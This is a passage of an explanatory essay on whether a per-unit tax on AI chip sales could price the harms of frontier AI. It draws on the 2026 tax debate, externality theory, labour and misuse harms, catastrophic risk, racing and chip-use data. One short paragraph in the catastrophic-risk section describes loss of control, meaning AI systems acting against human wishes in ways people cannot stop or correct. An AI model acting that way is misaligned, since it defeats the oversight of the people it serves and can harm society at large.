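# Can a per-unit tax on AI chip sales be justified as a way to price the harms of frontier AI?

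## What a per-unit chip tax is, and the argument for it

A per-unit chip tax is a fixed charge on every AI chip sold, whatever the chip's price. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). In 2026 American politicians and economists began seriously debating taxes on AI, mostly as a way to cover the costs of job losses. Another possible argument for a chip tax comes from the economics of pollution. If frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, harms people who take no part in buying or selling it, a tax on the chips could make their buyers pay for that harm.

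### The chips and who buys them

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and making or using a model mostly involves multiplying big tables of numbers. AI chips do huge numbers of these multiplications at once. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the amount of calculation and the hardware capacity to do it.

In a training run, thousands of linked chips work for weeks or months, passing text and other data through the model and adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. A single request takes very little computation, but a popular service handles enormous numbers of them. Developers also use chips for experiments, and the research group Epoch AI estimates this use separately from training and inference in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Faivre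 and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that developers need GPUs for training and again each time a user submits a query. The same chips can serve all of these uses, so a government that taxes a chip when it is sold does not know how it will be used.

Nvidia designs its chips and has TSMC manufacture them, according to the technology site AIMultiple. Like its rival AMD, it sells to outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats Google as the only direct customer for its own TPUs until sales to companies such as Anthropic in 2026. When Google designs a chip and uses it in its own data centre, it isn't obvious which payment counts as the sale.

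Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These are "hyperscalers", firms that run data centres on the largest scale and rent out much of the capacity. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, depend almost entirely on hyperscalers for their compute. A hyperscaler would therefore usually pay the chip tax, and the tax would affect the frontier developer only through the price of renting compute.

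### Pricing a harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920 with examples such as factory smoke. When a mill sells cloth, the price leaves out the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. The marginal external cost is the harm to others from one more unit of the activity, such as one more bolt of cloth or one more chip. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax equals the marginal external cost, so that the payer faces the full cost of the activity.

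An invented example shows why that is the right rate. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to make and, because sellers compete, also sells for $30,000. Five buyers each want one chip, which they value at $50,000, $44,000, $38,000, $34,000 and $31,000. Each chip does $6,000 of harm to outsiders. Without a tax, all five buy. But the buyer who values the chip at $31,000 gains only $1,000 from a purchase that costs other people $6,000, and the buyer who values it at $34,000 gains only $4,000. Society would be better off without those two sales. A $6,000 tax raises the price to $36,000, and only those two buyers drop out.

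| Tax per chip (invented) | Chips sold | Buyers' value above production cost | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | $47,000 | $30,000 | $17,000 | $0 |
| $3,000 | 4 | $46,000 | $24,000 | $22,000 | $12,000 |
| $6,000 | 3 | $42,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 | $18,000 |
| $13,000 | 2 | $34,000 | $12,000 | $22,000 | $26,000 |

Revenue does not count towards net benefit, because the tax only moves money from buyers to the government. In general, a buyer who values a chip at *v* buys it when *v* is greater than *c* + *t*, the production cost plus the tax. Society gains from the sale when *v* is greater than *c* + *e*, the production cost plus the external harm. If *t* = *e*, buyers therefore buy a chip exactly when society gains from the sale. A rough rate also works fairly well in this example, since a tax half the right size still achieves $5,000 of the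 possible $7,000 improvement.

The result depends on chips selling at production cost before the tax. If a dominant seller already charged $36,000, the two marginal buyers would not buy even without a tax. Adding a $6,000 tax to that price would also drive away the buyer willing to pay $38,000, whose purchase was worth making.

The tax base is what a government taxes. Here it is chips, though it could be electricity, profits or tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes. A per-unit tax takes a fixed sum for each item, and an ad valorem tax takes a percentage of the price. On the invented chip, a per-unit tax of $6,000 and an ad valorem tax of 20 per cent initially raise the same amount. If the chip's price halves, the ad valorem tax falls to $3,000, although the chip does as much harm as before. This is the main reason to prefer a per-unit tax when the purpose is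 to price harm.

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht takes a distinction from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood between taxes on the stock of compute (the GPUs and data centres) and taxes on the flow of what it produces. A chip tax falls on the stock, and the buyer pays it only once, however the chip is used over the years it runs.

### Correcting, raising money, redistributing

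Governments tax to change behaviour, to raise revenue and to redistribute income. One tax can serve all three purposes, but they call for different rates. In the invented example, a treasury that cared only about revenue would choose the $13,000 tax over the $6,000 one, and would want some tax even if the chips harmed nobody. The $6,000 tax is meant to correct for the chips' harms, so the case for it would hold even if the government returned all the revenue to the public.

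In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel say the actual proposals face the same tension, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

Redistribution also raises the question of incidence, which is who bears a tax once prices have adjusted. If a cloud company passes the whole tax on to its customers, a tax meant to take money from cloud companies has failed. Faivre and Cen note that higher prices are often how a corrective tax reduces demand, so a corrective tax may be working as intended when it is passed on.

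### The debate of 2026

Most people who proposed taxing compute in 2026 were thinking about jobs and revenue. Some critics trace the idea to 2017, when Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that displace workers (Ostertag, 2026, *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*). In March 2026 Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, said the United States should stop taxing labour and start taxing AI. He argued that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, and that the country should not discourage employers from hiring (reported in Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*).

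A Wall Street Journal article in May brought the "compute tax", a levy on the processing power that trains and runs AI, to a much wider audience. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the newspaper that six months earlier one heard of the idea "only in very select circles". A summary of the article on the payments-industry site PYMNTS, *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), describes two versions of the tax, one paid by data-centre operators and the other by businesses and consumers according to the tokens they use. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the Journal that the tax was "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", a remark that Michel (2026) disputes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Johnson's remark is the closest that the prominent supporters came to a corrective argument, and the harm he had in mind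 was automation.

More detailed proposals followed in the summer, some of them as bills in Congress. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes several of them:

- Representative Greg Casar proposed a tax on tokens, at a rate linked to the unemployment rate, with the money going to job programmes.
- Representative Andrea Salinas proposed 1 cent on each kilowatt-hour that larger data centres consume. This is a per-unit tax, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.
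- Senator Ron Wyden shared a draft proposal, not yet a bill, for a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. This one is ad valorem.

Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, in their *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), explain that Wyden's tax would pay for help to affected workers and communities. They list costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, such as higher energy prices. But they promise that the tax will not end data-centre development, and support this by saying that construction "is not slowing down". That is reassuring if the tax is meant to raise money, but a corrective tax that left construction unchanged would correct very little.

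By October, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, had listed 34 options for local, state and federal government. Two of them, a computer equipment tax and an AI chip tariff or export fee, fall on chips. The aims Ramzanali gives at the outset include making data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking corporate power, but they do not include addressing harm done by the most capable models.

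Even the blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), who defends a tax on GPUs in particular, does so mainly to raise revenue rather than to price AI's harms. The tax would be a temporary last resort for a government that has lost its income-tax receipts to sudden automation and faces a debt crisis. It would come on top of a 30 per cent value-added tax, a 2 per cent land tax and a 35 per cent corporate tax. The tax would also slightly slow the adoption of robots, which the blogger calls "a minor bonus".

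### The argument in six premises

The best-known proposals contain very little of the argument for using a chip tax to price the harms of frontier AI. Faivre and Cen provide more. They list catastrophic risk as a possible externality of AI and compute as a possible tax base, and they give the textbook rule for setting the rate. Together, these points form the following argument.

1. Frontier AI imposes net harm on outsiders, and nobody compensates them for it.
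2. That harm rises with the number of AI chips sold.
3. Buyers and sellers of chips would respond to a tax in ways that reduce the harm.
4. No other tax base does the job better.
5. A government can set the rate well enough for a price to work better than a cap or legal liability.
6. A government can collect the tax without large leakage, meaning activity that moves out of the tax's reach and so continues untaxed.

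**Therefore:** a government should charge a fixed sum on each AI chip sold, equal to its best estimate of the marginal external cost.

The harm has to be *net* harm because AI may also benefit outsiders, and if the benefits are larger, the correct tax is a subsidy. Albrecht suggests two such benefits. Chip makers may learn from producing in volume, and others may then profit from what they learned. A general-purpose technology also lets later inventors build things that bring the original chip buyer no income. He doesn't rely heavily on either benefit because he distrusts arguments that assert whatever externality is convenient, and that distrust applies equally to the harms.

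The link between harm and chip sales looks weaker at first sight. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo pointed out to the Journal that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. The tax would be the same for a chip used in weather forecasting as for one used to train a frontier model.

Even if chip sales were closely linked to harm, the tax might not change much. Faivre and Cen note the standard worry that firms will treat a corrective tax as a fee and carry on as long as the activity remains profitable. A frontier developer with fast-growing revenue might do that, while a university laboratory might cancel its order.

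The fourth and fifth premises compare a chip tax with other policies. A chip tax could do some good and still be the wrong choice if a tax on large training runs would target the harms better, or if a limit on quantity would be safer than a price when nobody knows the marginal external cost. Liability, which makes a developer pay for damage after it happens, might not require an advance estimate of the average harm.

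Senator Mike Rounds warned of leakage in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), saying that if AI is taxed, "it goes elsewhere". Bayesian Investor accepts that this is a serious long-run problem but argues that data centres take years to move.

These premises can each fail to some degree, and the consequences depend on which one fails. If chip sales track the harm only loosely, there may still be a case for a low rate. If some buyers can avoid the tax, each dollar of tax reduces harm by less. If taxing something else would work better, a chip tax may still be better than nothing. But if frontier AI benefits outsiders on balance, no positive rate is justified, even if the other premises hold.

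Another objection applies even if all six are true. Firms buy chips as inputs for making other things. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government raising revenue should leave inputs untaxed and tax final consumption instead, a principle known as production efficiency. Albrecht and Michel both rest much of their case on it. Michel argues that a tax on GPUs raises costs before anyone has produced a final good or service, and that the extra cost builds up through each later stage of production, so the hidden tax on a product depends on how many stages it went through. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), whose framework Albrecht considers the most careful in this debate, also want governments to distinguish final AI services from productive capital. The principle concerns taxes meant to raise money, in a model without externalities. It therefore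 counts directly against a chip tax meant to fund a safety net, but much less clearly against one meant to price a harm.

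## Which harms of frontier AI are externalities

The argument for a corrective chip tax begins with the premise that frontier AI does net harm to outsiders and that nobody compensates them. Economists who write about AI taxes often leave this premise alone. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, count the taxing of negative externalities among the standard lessons of tax theory, but a footnote says that their own analysis covers only taxes that raise revenue. Faivre and Cen do take up the question. They list eight kinds of harm in a table of "potential" externalities, which looks like this in condensed form:

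| Harm | Who bears it | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for electricity and water | Nearby communities, especially poorer residents | AI shares data centres with other computing, and the effect depends on the local grid and water supply |
| Replacement of workers | Workers and public budgets | Displacement looks much like ordinary productivity growth |
| Emissions, resource use and electronic waste | Ecosystems, neighbours, future users of the resources | Damage varies with location, energy source and cooling method |
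| Misinformation | Users, platforms and public institutions that check and correct it | Harm is diffuse and hard to trace to particular outputs |
| Bias and discrimination | Protected groups | Individual cases are hard to observe or link to a system |
| Loss of privacy | People whose data the systems absorb | Privacy is hard to value, and harm may stay hidden for years |
| Cyberattacks | Firms, governments, infrastructure operators | Nobody knows in advance which capabilities people will misuse |
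| Catastrophic risk | Society at large and future generations | Both the probability and the damage are speculative |

Faivre and Cen themselves suspect that taxes are poorly suited to rights-based harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. If a biased system refuses someone a loan, that person needs a fair decision, which a payment to the treasury does not provide. Misinformation does harm people, who spend time checking what they read, but it is mostly not a harm of frontier AI in particular, because older and cheaper models can also write false news stories.

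### Real and pecuniary externalities

Suppose a new data centre raises the price of electricity in a town from $10 to $11 a unit, and the town's households keep using 100 units. The households pay $100 more without having agreed to it, and the generating companies receive that $100. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works only through prices. A real externality destroys or uses up something of value, and no price covers the loss. For example, when smoke from a power station makes the neighbours ill, their loss is not matched by a gain to anyone else.

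In well-functioning competitive markets, a pecuniary externality does not justify a tax on efficiency grounds. The data centre already pays $11 a unit, which covers the cost of generating the extra power. If a tax kept it away, the households would save $100, the generators would lose $100, and whatever the data centre would have gained from the power beyond its price would be lost. The town may still want to help its poorer households, but the reason would be redistribution rather than efficiency.

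This reasoning assumes that prices reflect costs, that people can insure against large risks, and that workers can find other work. When those assumptions fail, a price change can cause real waste. Most of the difficult cases below involve price changes under these conditions.

### Electricity and water

Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio, an electricity company, told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. They also cite reports that electricity prices rose 267 per cent over five years, without specifying which prices, and projections that data centres' electricity use will double between 2024 and 2030. They take the higher bills as strong evidence of an externality. But some of the increase is only a pecuniary externality, because when extra demand raises the price of power, generators gain roughly what households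 lose.

Their better argument is about how utilities set prices. A utility has to build lines and generating capacity for the demand it expects from data centres. If the demand never appears, the regulator may let the utility recover the cost from all its customers, including households whose use has not changed. The idle equipment is a real cost, and the wrong people pay for it. Something similar can happen with water. Because suppliers keep the price of drinking water close to the cost of pipes and treatment so that everyone can afford it, a data centre in a dry area does not pay for the shortage it makes worse. Faivre and Cen mention accounts of interrupted supply in communities that host data centres.

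Governments have begun to charge for some of these costs directly. Ohio's regulator makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted electricity capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Critics have pointed out flaws in the rule. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

These measures matter for a chip tax because, as Faivre and Cen warn about environmental costs, a tax on AI may count the same damage twice. They say it should therefore cover only damage that no other tax covers. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that powering a chip over its life causes $800 of climate damage, and that a carbon tax collects $800 from the power station, which adds it to the price of electricity. The chip's owner has then already paid for the damage, and another $800 tax on the chip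 would make the owner pay $1,600 for $800 of harm. If the carbon tax collected only $300, $500 of damage would remain unpriced, though the obvious fix would be to raise the carbon tax.

### Job losses

The number of jobs AI has destroyed is disputed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (*The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026) cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and more than 100,000 layoffs of technology workers in 2025. They say employers attributed over half of those 2025 layoffs mainly to AI. Ostertag replies that at most 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation, and that technological change has never caused a lasting fall in the overall demand for labour. Neither kind of evidence is very good, because employers may have other reasons for blaming AI, and a share of jobs "at risk" is a forecast.

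Even very large job losses are not necessarily a real externality. Faivre and Cen, who worry a good deal about displacement, accept that at the scale of the economy "labor substitution is not itself an externality", although they think its wider effects may be externalities.

Suppose an employee earns $60,000 a year. The employer buys an AI system that does the same work for $20,000, and the employee finds another job at $45,000. The employee loses $15,000 a year, while the employer saves $40,000, some of which may reach customers as lower prices. Overall, people are $25,000 better off, because the old work still gets done and the employee now produces something else as well. A tax high enough to prevent the change would save the employee $15,000 but cost everyone else $40,000. A transfer would protect the employee's income at a lower cost. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches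 the same conclusion with a formal model in which, if AI raises total output, transfers from the workers it helps to the workers it replaces can leave both groups better off. Real transfers have costs, but the model's transfers don't reduce output because it assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax rate.

The calculation also changes if the employee never finds another job. Leaving aside the value of free time, the employee then loses $60,000 while the employer saves only $40,000, and society has spent $20,000 on AI to do work that a willing person could have done. Faivre and Cen point out that governments also lose payroll tax and pay more in benefits when firms replace workers, and that firms have no reason to take this into account. This is a distortion, but it comes largely from taxes on employment. Albrecht cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who observes that an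 American company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one earning the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Albrecht would correct that difference before introducing a new tax on the machines.

### When wage losses cause inefficiency

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, agree that wage losses from new technology are pecuniary externalities but deny that this makes them harmless. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, nearly everyone would insure against a technology that made their labour worthless, and when AI arrived the winners would compensate the losers under the contract. No such insurance exists, because nobody could describe AI in a contract before anyone had thought of it, and because the likely winners would know more about its progress than the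 people they were insuring. Workers therefore carry a risk that they would have paid to avoid, and in that sense the economy is inefficient.

If redistribution costs little, the government can compensate workers afterwards, as the insurance would have. If it costs a lot, say because taxing the winners greatly reduces output, the government may be unable to compensate workers fully. AI could then reduce social welfare, provided society cares enough about inequality. This is a serious argument for caring about wages, but it is hard to turn into a corrective tax rate, because the size of the loss depends on how much more a dollar matters to a displaced worker than to a shareholder and on how well the safety net works. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that guiding innovation towards workers' interests is worth more when safety nets are less efficient.

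Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas make a bolder claim. They think layoffs impose a cost that would justify a tax even if the government gave no weight to workers' welfare, because the layoffs also hurt other firms. Their model has *N* identical firms whose customers include one another's workers. A firm that automates a task saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The displaced worker recovers only some of the lost income, and so spends less. For each automated task the industry loses sales of

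ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

where *w* is the wage, η is the share of lost income that the worker recovers, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods. Since the firms divide the market equally, the firm that automates loses only ℓ/*N*. Its rivals lose the rest, and the corrective tax on each automated task is therefore ℓ(1 − 1/*N*).

In the model's illustrative case, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of the income they lost. If we also assume ten firms and a wage of $50,000, both invented for this example, automating a task saves $35,000, before the cost of fitting the AI into the firm's work, and destroys $17,500 of demand. The automating firm bears only $1,750 of that loss, so the tax would be the remaining $15,750. Firms automate too much even though they can all see what is happening,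 because one firm holding back would not stop the others. With a very large number of firms, the model's illustrative values imply twice as much automation as would maximise the firms' combined profits.

The result depends on how displaced workers fare. If they recover all their income, the externality disappears, and if they move into better-paid work, it becomes positive and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect neither, because workers in past waves of displacement suffered large and lasting losses. The externality also disappears if there is only one firm, and it shrinks if owners spend their extra profits in the same industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect to be visible, and they describe their finding as a vulnerability.

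In the basic version of the model, this externality again looks pecuniary rather than real. Firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so a fall in demand lowers only the price of their goods. Rival firms lose revenue, but their customers pay less for the same goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by adding up profits and wages in money. They concede, when they let AI raise output, that this measure understates what consumers gain from lower prices.

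Lost demand does real damage when it leaves people and equipment idle. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies an economy where this can happen because wages adjust slowly. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital, who save more of it, which can cause a slump with high unemployment. In the model, the central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, though it may have to accept higher inflation for a while and cannot cut further if rates reach zero. Fornaro and Wolf would supplement the rate cuts with employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which raise demand and make workers cheaper to hire. A chip tax would at best be a substitute for these policies.

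A per-unit chip tax might also discourage AI use when policy should encourage it. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that a tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI instead makes them more productive, and that the opposite mistake also causes losses. They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when real wages rise. A fixed tax per chip would not adjust as wages change.

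### Cyberattacks and other misuse

The victim of a cyberattack usually has no part in the sale of the AI that helped the attacker. Recent frontier models have reduced the effort, money and skill an attack requires, according to Faivre and Cen, who divide the resulting costs into direct losses, legal costs, and spending on insurance and stronger security. These costs use up resources as well as transferring money, since a hospital that hires security staff because attacks have become easier is using labour that could have done something else.

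Criminal law addresses part of the harm by punishing attackers, but only those the police can identify and reach, and punishing an attacker does not by itself make the model's developer pay. A developer that monitors its users or delays a release bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to potential victims. Developers are therefore likely to do too little of both, unless regulation or concern for their reputation leads them to do more.

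The size of the net harm is much less clear. It is the extra damage that frontier models make possible, minus the damage that defenders prevent by using the same models to find and repair flaws. Total cybercrime losses don't measure this, because much cybercrime would happen without frontier AI. The net harm could change with each new model, and it may depend on whether defenders or attackers get access first. Misuse is therefore a real externality of uncertain size, and a tax based on gross losses would be too high.

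### Catastrophic risk

Loss of control refers to AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Faivre and Cen group it with severe misuse, such as using AI to develop biological weapons. If these dangers are real, they fit the definition of an externality better than anything else in the table. The developer collects the profits from a more capable model, while everyone, including people not yet born, shares a risk that no price reflects. A court could not collect damages larger than the developer's assets and insurance, and the worst disasters might leave no one alive to sue.

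A developer's owners and staff would suffer in a catastrophe too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they would bear only a very small part of the total loss, and they may expect a rival to build the dangerous system if they do not.

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, and Faivre and Cen call the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative". They add that the possibility of catastrophe already harms society through fear and the precautions people take. The fear is a weak basis for a tax because it may be groundless, and Faivre and Cen observe that developers may feed it themselves by advertising how powerful their models are. The expected loss from the catastrophe is a better basis, though it is very difficult to put a money value on it. People who think the probability is practically zero will not accept this part of the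 premise, but those who think it is even modest may consider the expected loss larger than all the other harms combined.

### The pressure on rivals to hurry

When one developer makes progress, its competitors have a reason to speed up. Some of what they lose is business that the leader gains. But competitors who hurry may test less and take more risks, which could harm outsiders.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the danger of a catastrophe might not slow AI developers down. In its model, the risk falls equally on all competitors, whichever of them deploys the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying first is worth 100 to a developer and that each developer's expected loss from catastrophe is 40. A developer gets 60 if it goes first and minus 40 if its rival does, a difference of 100. If the expected loss rises to 400, the two outcomes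 become minus 300 and minus 400, and the difference is still 100. A much worse catastrophe therefore gives neither developer any more reason to wait. This result assumes that somebody will deploy the technology anyway, so it doesn't apply to a developer whose restraint would prevent the catastrophe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which speed itself adds to the danger. Each laboratory gains from moving faster but bears only part of the added hazard. In an illustrative calculation, three competing laboratories get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research effort would extend it to 69 months. The paper divides the extra danger from racing between the commercial contest and the hazard that laboratories do not bear. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the extra danger if the probability of catastrophe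 at full speed is 75 per cent, and for 44 per cent if that probability is 25 per cent. These shares are averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, because the order affects the result. The probabilities of catastrophe are assumed, so the results illustrate how racing could matter but do not measure how much it does.

For a corrective tax, racing pressure is best counted as part of the catastrophic and misuse harms. A developer's progress creates danger both directly and by making its rivals hurry, and the marginal external cost includes both. If an estimate already includes the rivals' response, adding racing as a separate harm would be the kind of double counting that Faivre and Cen warn about.

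### Benefits to outsiders

The two benefits that Albrecht suggests, learning by chip makers and later inventions, count against the premise of *net* harm. He discusses them under a heading that puts the optimal tax rate below zero. His discussion of later inventions draws on work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg on general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity, which spread through the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions.

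The right tax would be the harm to outsiders minus these benefits. If a chip did outsiders $6,000 of harm, as in the previous section's invented example, and $2,000 of good, the tax would be $4,000. If it did $9,000 of good, the right policy would be a subsidy of $3,000.

Albrecht claims less in his text than in his heading. He admits that nearly all the learning may stay inside Nvidia, in which case the company already profits from it and there is no externality. (Some of what TSMC learns from making Nvidia's chips could still help Nvidia's rivals, whose chips it also makes.) He doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy, and concludes only that it is not obvious that compute should be taxed.

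The benefits from later inventions are more convincing, but counting every useful thing that AI does would exaggerate them. A drug company that discovers a medicine faster earns money from it, so it already has a reason to buy the chips. The spillover is the benefit that neither the company nor its suppliers can charge for, such as the lessons other researchers take from its published results. Patents, research grants and tax breaks already reward part of this spillover, so benefits can be counted twice, just as harms can. Only the spillover from one more chip matters, and it may be small even if computing as a whole has been enormously valuable.

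Albrecht's argument weakens the case for a tax on computing in general. It applies less to catastrophic risk, because benefits such as better weather forecasts and cheaper chips do not compensate people for a large enough chance of disaster. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle how large that chance would have to be, so it remains a matter of judgement.

### The harms that justify a corrective tax

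Catastrophic risk and serious misuse, including the effect of racing on each, remain grounds for a corrective tax. Unpaid grid costs, water shortages and untaxed emissions are also externalities, but utility charges and environmental taxes can price them more directly, so a chip tax should cover at most what those leave out. Job losses are a reason to help workers, and might justify temporarily slowing automation in a slump that central banks cannot end, but they do not justify a permanent charge on chips. The first premise is therefore plausible for fewer harms than the public debate suggests, and it depends heavily on a risk that nobody has been able to measure.

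## Whether the number of chips sold tracks the harm

The second premise is that the harm from frontier AI rises with the number of AI chips sold. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk or serious misuse directly, so a government that wants to charge for them has to tax a proxy, something easier to measure that rises and falls with the harm.

There is a good case for using chip sales as a proxy for the harm, because training a frontier model requires a very large number of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training and running AI on a large scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre. Models also become more capable, fairly predictably, as developers use more compute. Officials can find and count chips because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain,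 whereas people can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost.

All this shows that frontier developers need many chips. To justify a chip tax, it must also be true that a large share of the chips sold go to frontier developers, or that other buyers do comparable harm with theirs. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing from controls. They also warn that a narrow model may have dangerous capabilities even if its developer needed few chips to train it. Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same hardware, so the harm per chip can change while sales stay the same.

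### Where the chips go

Epoch AI measures compute in H100 equivalents, which convert chips of all kinds into the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same computing speed. By the end of 2025 the chips sold worldwide added up to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million of these were running. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much five leading frontier developers were using at that date:

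| Developer | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

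Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of those running. That share depends on how long chips are assumed to take to go into service. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half of them.

Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but says it likely includes smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and AI for biology, robotics, images and sound. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online, are another large use. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between recommender systems and frontier AI. Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models.

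Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research and development. Anthropic leans further towards research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it for research and development and, by estimate, less than a third for serving customers.

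Developers use most of their research computing before the final training run, to test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 per cent at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual computation than of the spending.

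If all five developers resembled OpenAI, with half of their compute going to research and a tenth of that to final training runs, those runs would have used roughly 2 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This estimate combines figures from two different years and uses spending as a proxy for chips, but the share is small even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three.

As an estimate of the share of chips involved in the harm, 2 per cent seems much too low, and 38 per cent probably includes a good deal of harmless work. The final run produces the dangerous model, if there is one, but developers discover the methods in earlier experiments, and other developers may learn of them. Inference matters too, since that is when a criminal uses a model or an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, though most inference consists of ordinary requests. The 38 per cent figure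 also leaves out any harm done with models from outside the five companies.

### One rate for buyers who do different harm

Peter Diamond showed in 1973 that when a government must charge all buyers the same corrective tax but their purchases do different amounts of harm, the best rate is an average of the buyers' marginal external costs, weighted by how strongly each buyer responds to the price.

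The reason is easiest to see by raising the tax a little. Suppose that the tax is already *t* per chip and that a further $1 makes group *i* buy *b*ᵢ fewer chips. Each chip that the group gives up would have done *e*ᵢ of harm, which society now avoids. But the buyer who drops out valued the chip at *t* more than it cost to make, and society loses that value. The net gain per chip is therefore *e*ᵢ − *t*. It is positive for buyers who do more harm than the tax charges them for and negative for the others. The tax is at its best level when the gains and losses across all the groups cancel out, which happens at

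*t* = (*b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + …) / (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + …)

A buyer who does great harm but ignores the price hardly affects the tax rate, because raising the tax would not change what that buyer does. If one developer's purchases push its rivals to buy more, the formula has to use each buyer's response to the tax after all buyers have adjusted to one another.

An invented example with three groups of buyers shows how much a single rate can achieve. Chips cost $40,000, which is the full cost of supplying them, and buyers pay the whole of any tax on top. Frontier developers do $30,000 of harm per chip and buy 1 chip fewer for each $1 of tax. Inference firms do $5,000 of harm per chip and buy 3 fewer. Laboratories that use AI for science do no harm and buy 4 fewer. The best single tax is

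(1 × $30,000 + 3 × $5,000 + 4 × $0) / 8 = $5,625

Without a tax, frontier developers buy 30,000 chips that are worth less to them than the production cost plus the harm. The shortfall ranges from zero to $30,000 per chip and averages $15,000, so the total welfare loss is $450 million. The other figures come from the same kind of calculation.

| Buyers (invented) | Harm per chip | Welfare loss without a tax | Chips given up at $5,625 | Welfare loss at $5,625 |
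|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | $30,000 | $450.00 million | 5,625 | $297.07 million |
| Inference firms | $5,000 | $37.50 million | 16,875 | $0.59 million |
| Laboratories | $0 | $0 | 22,500 | $63.28 million |
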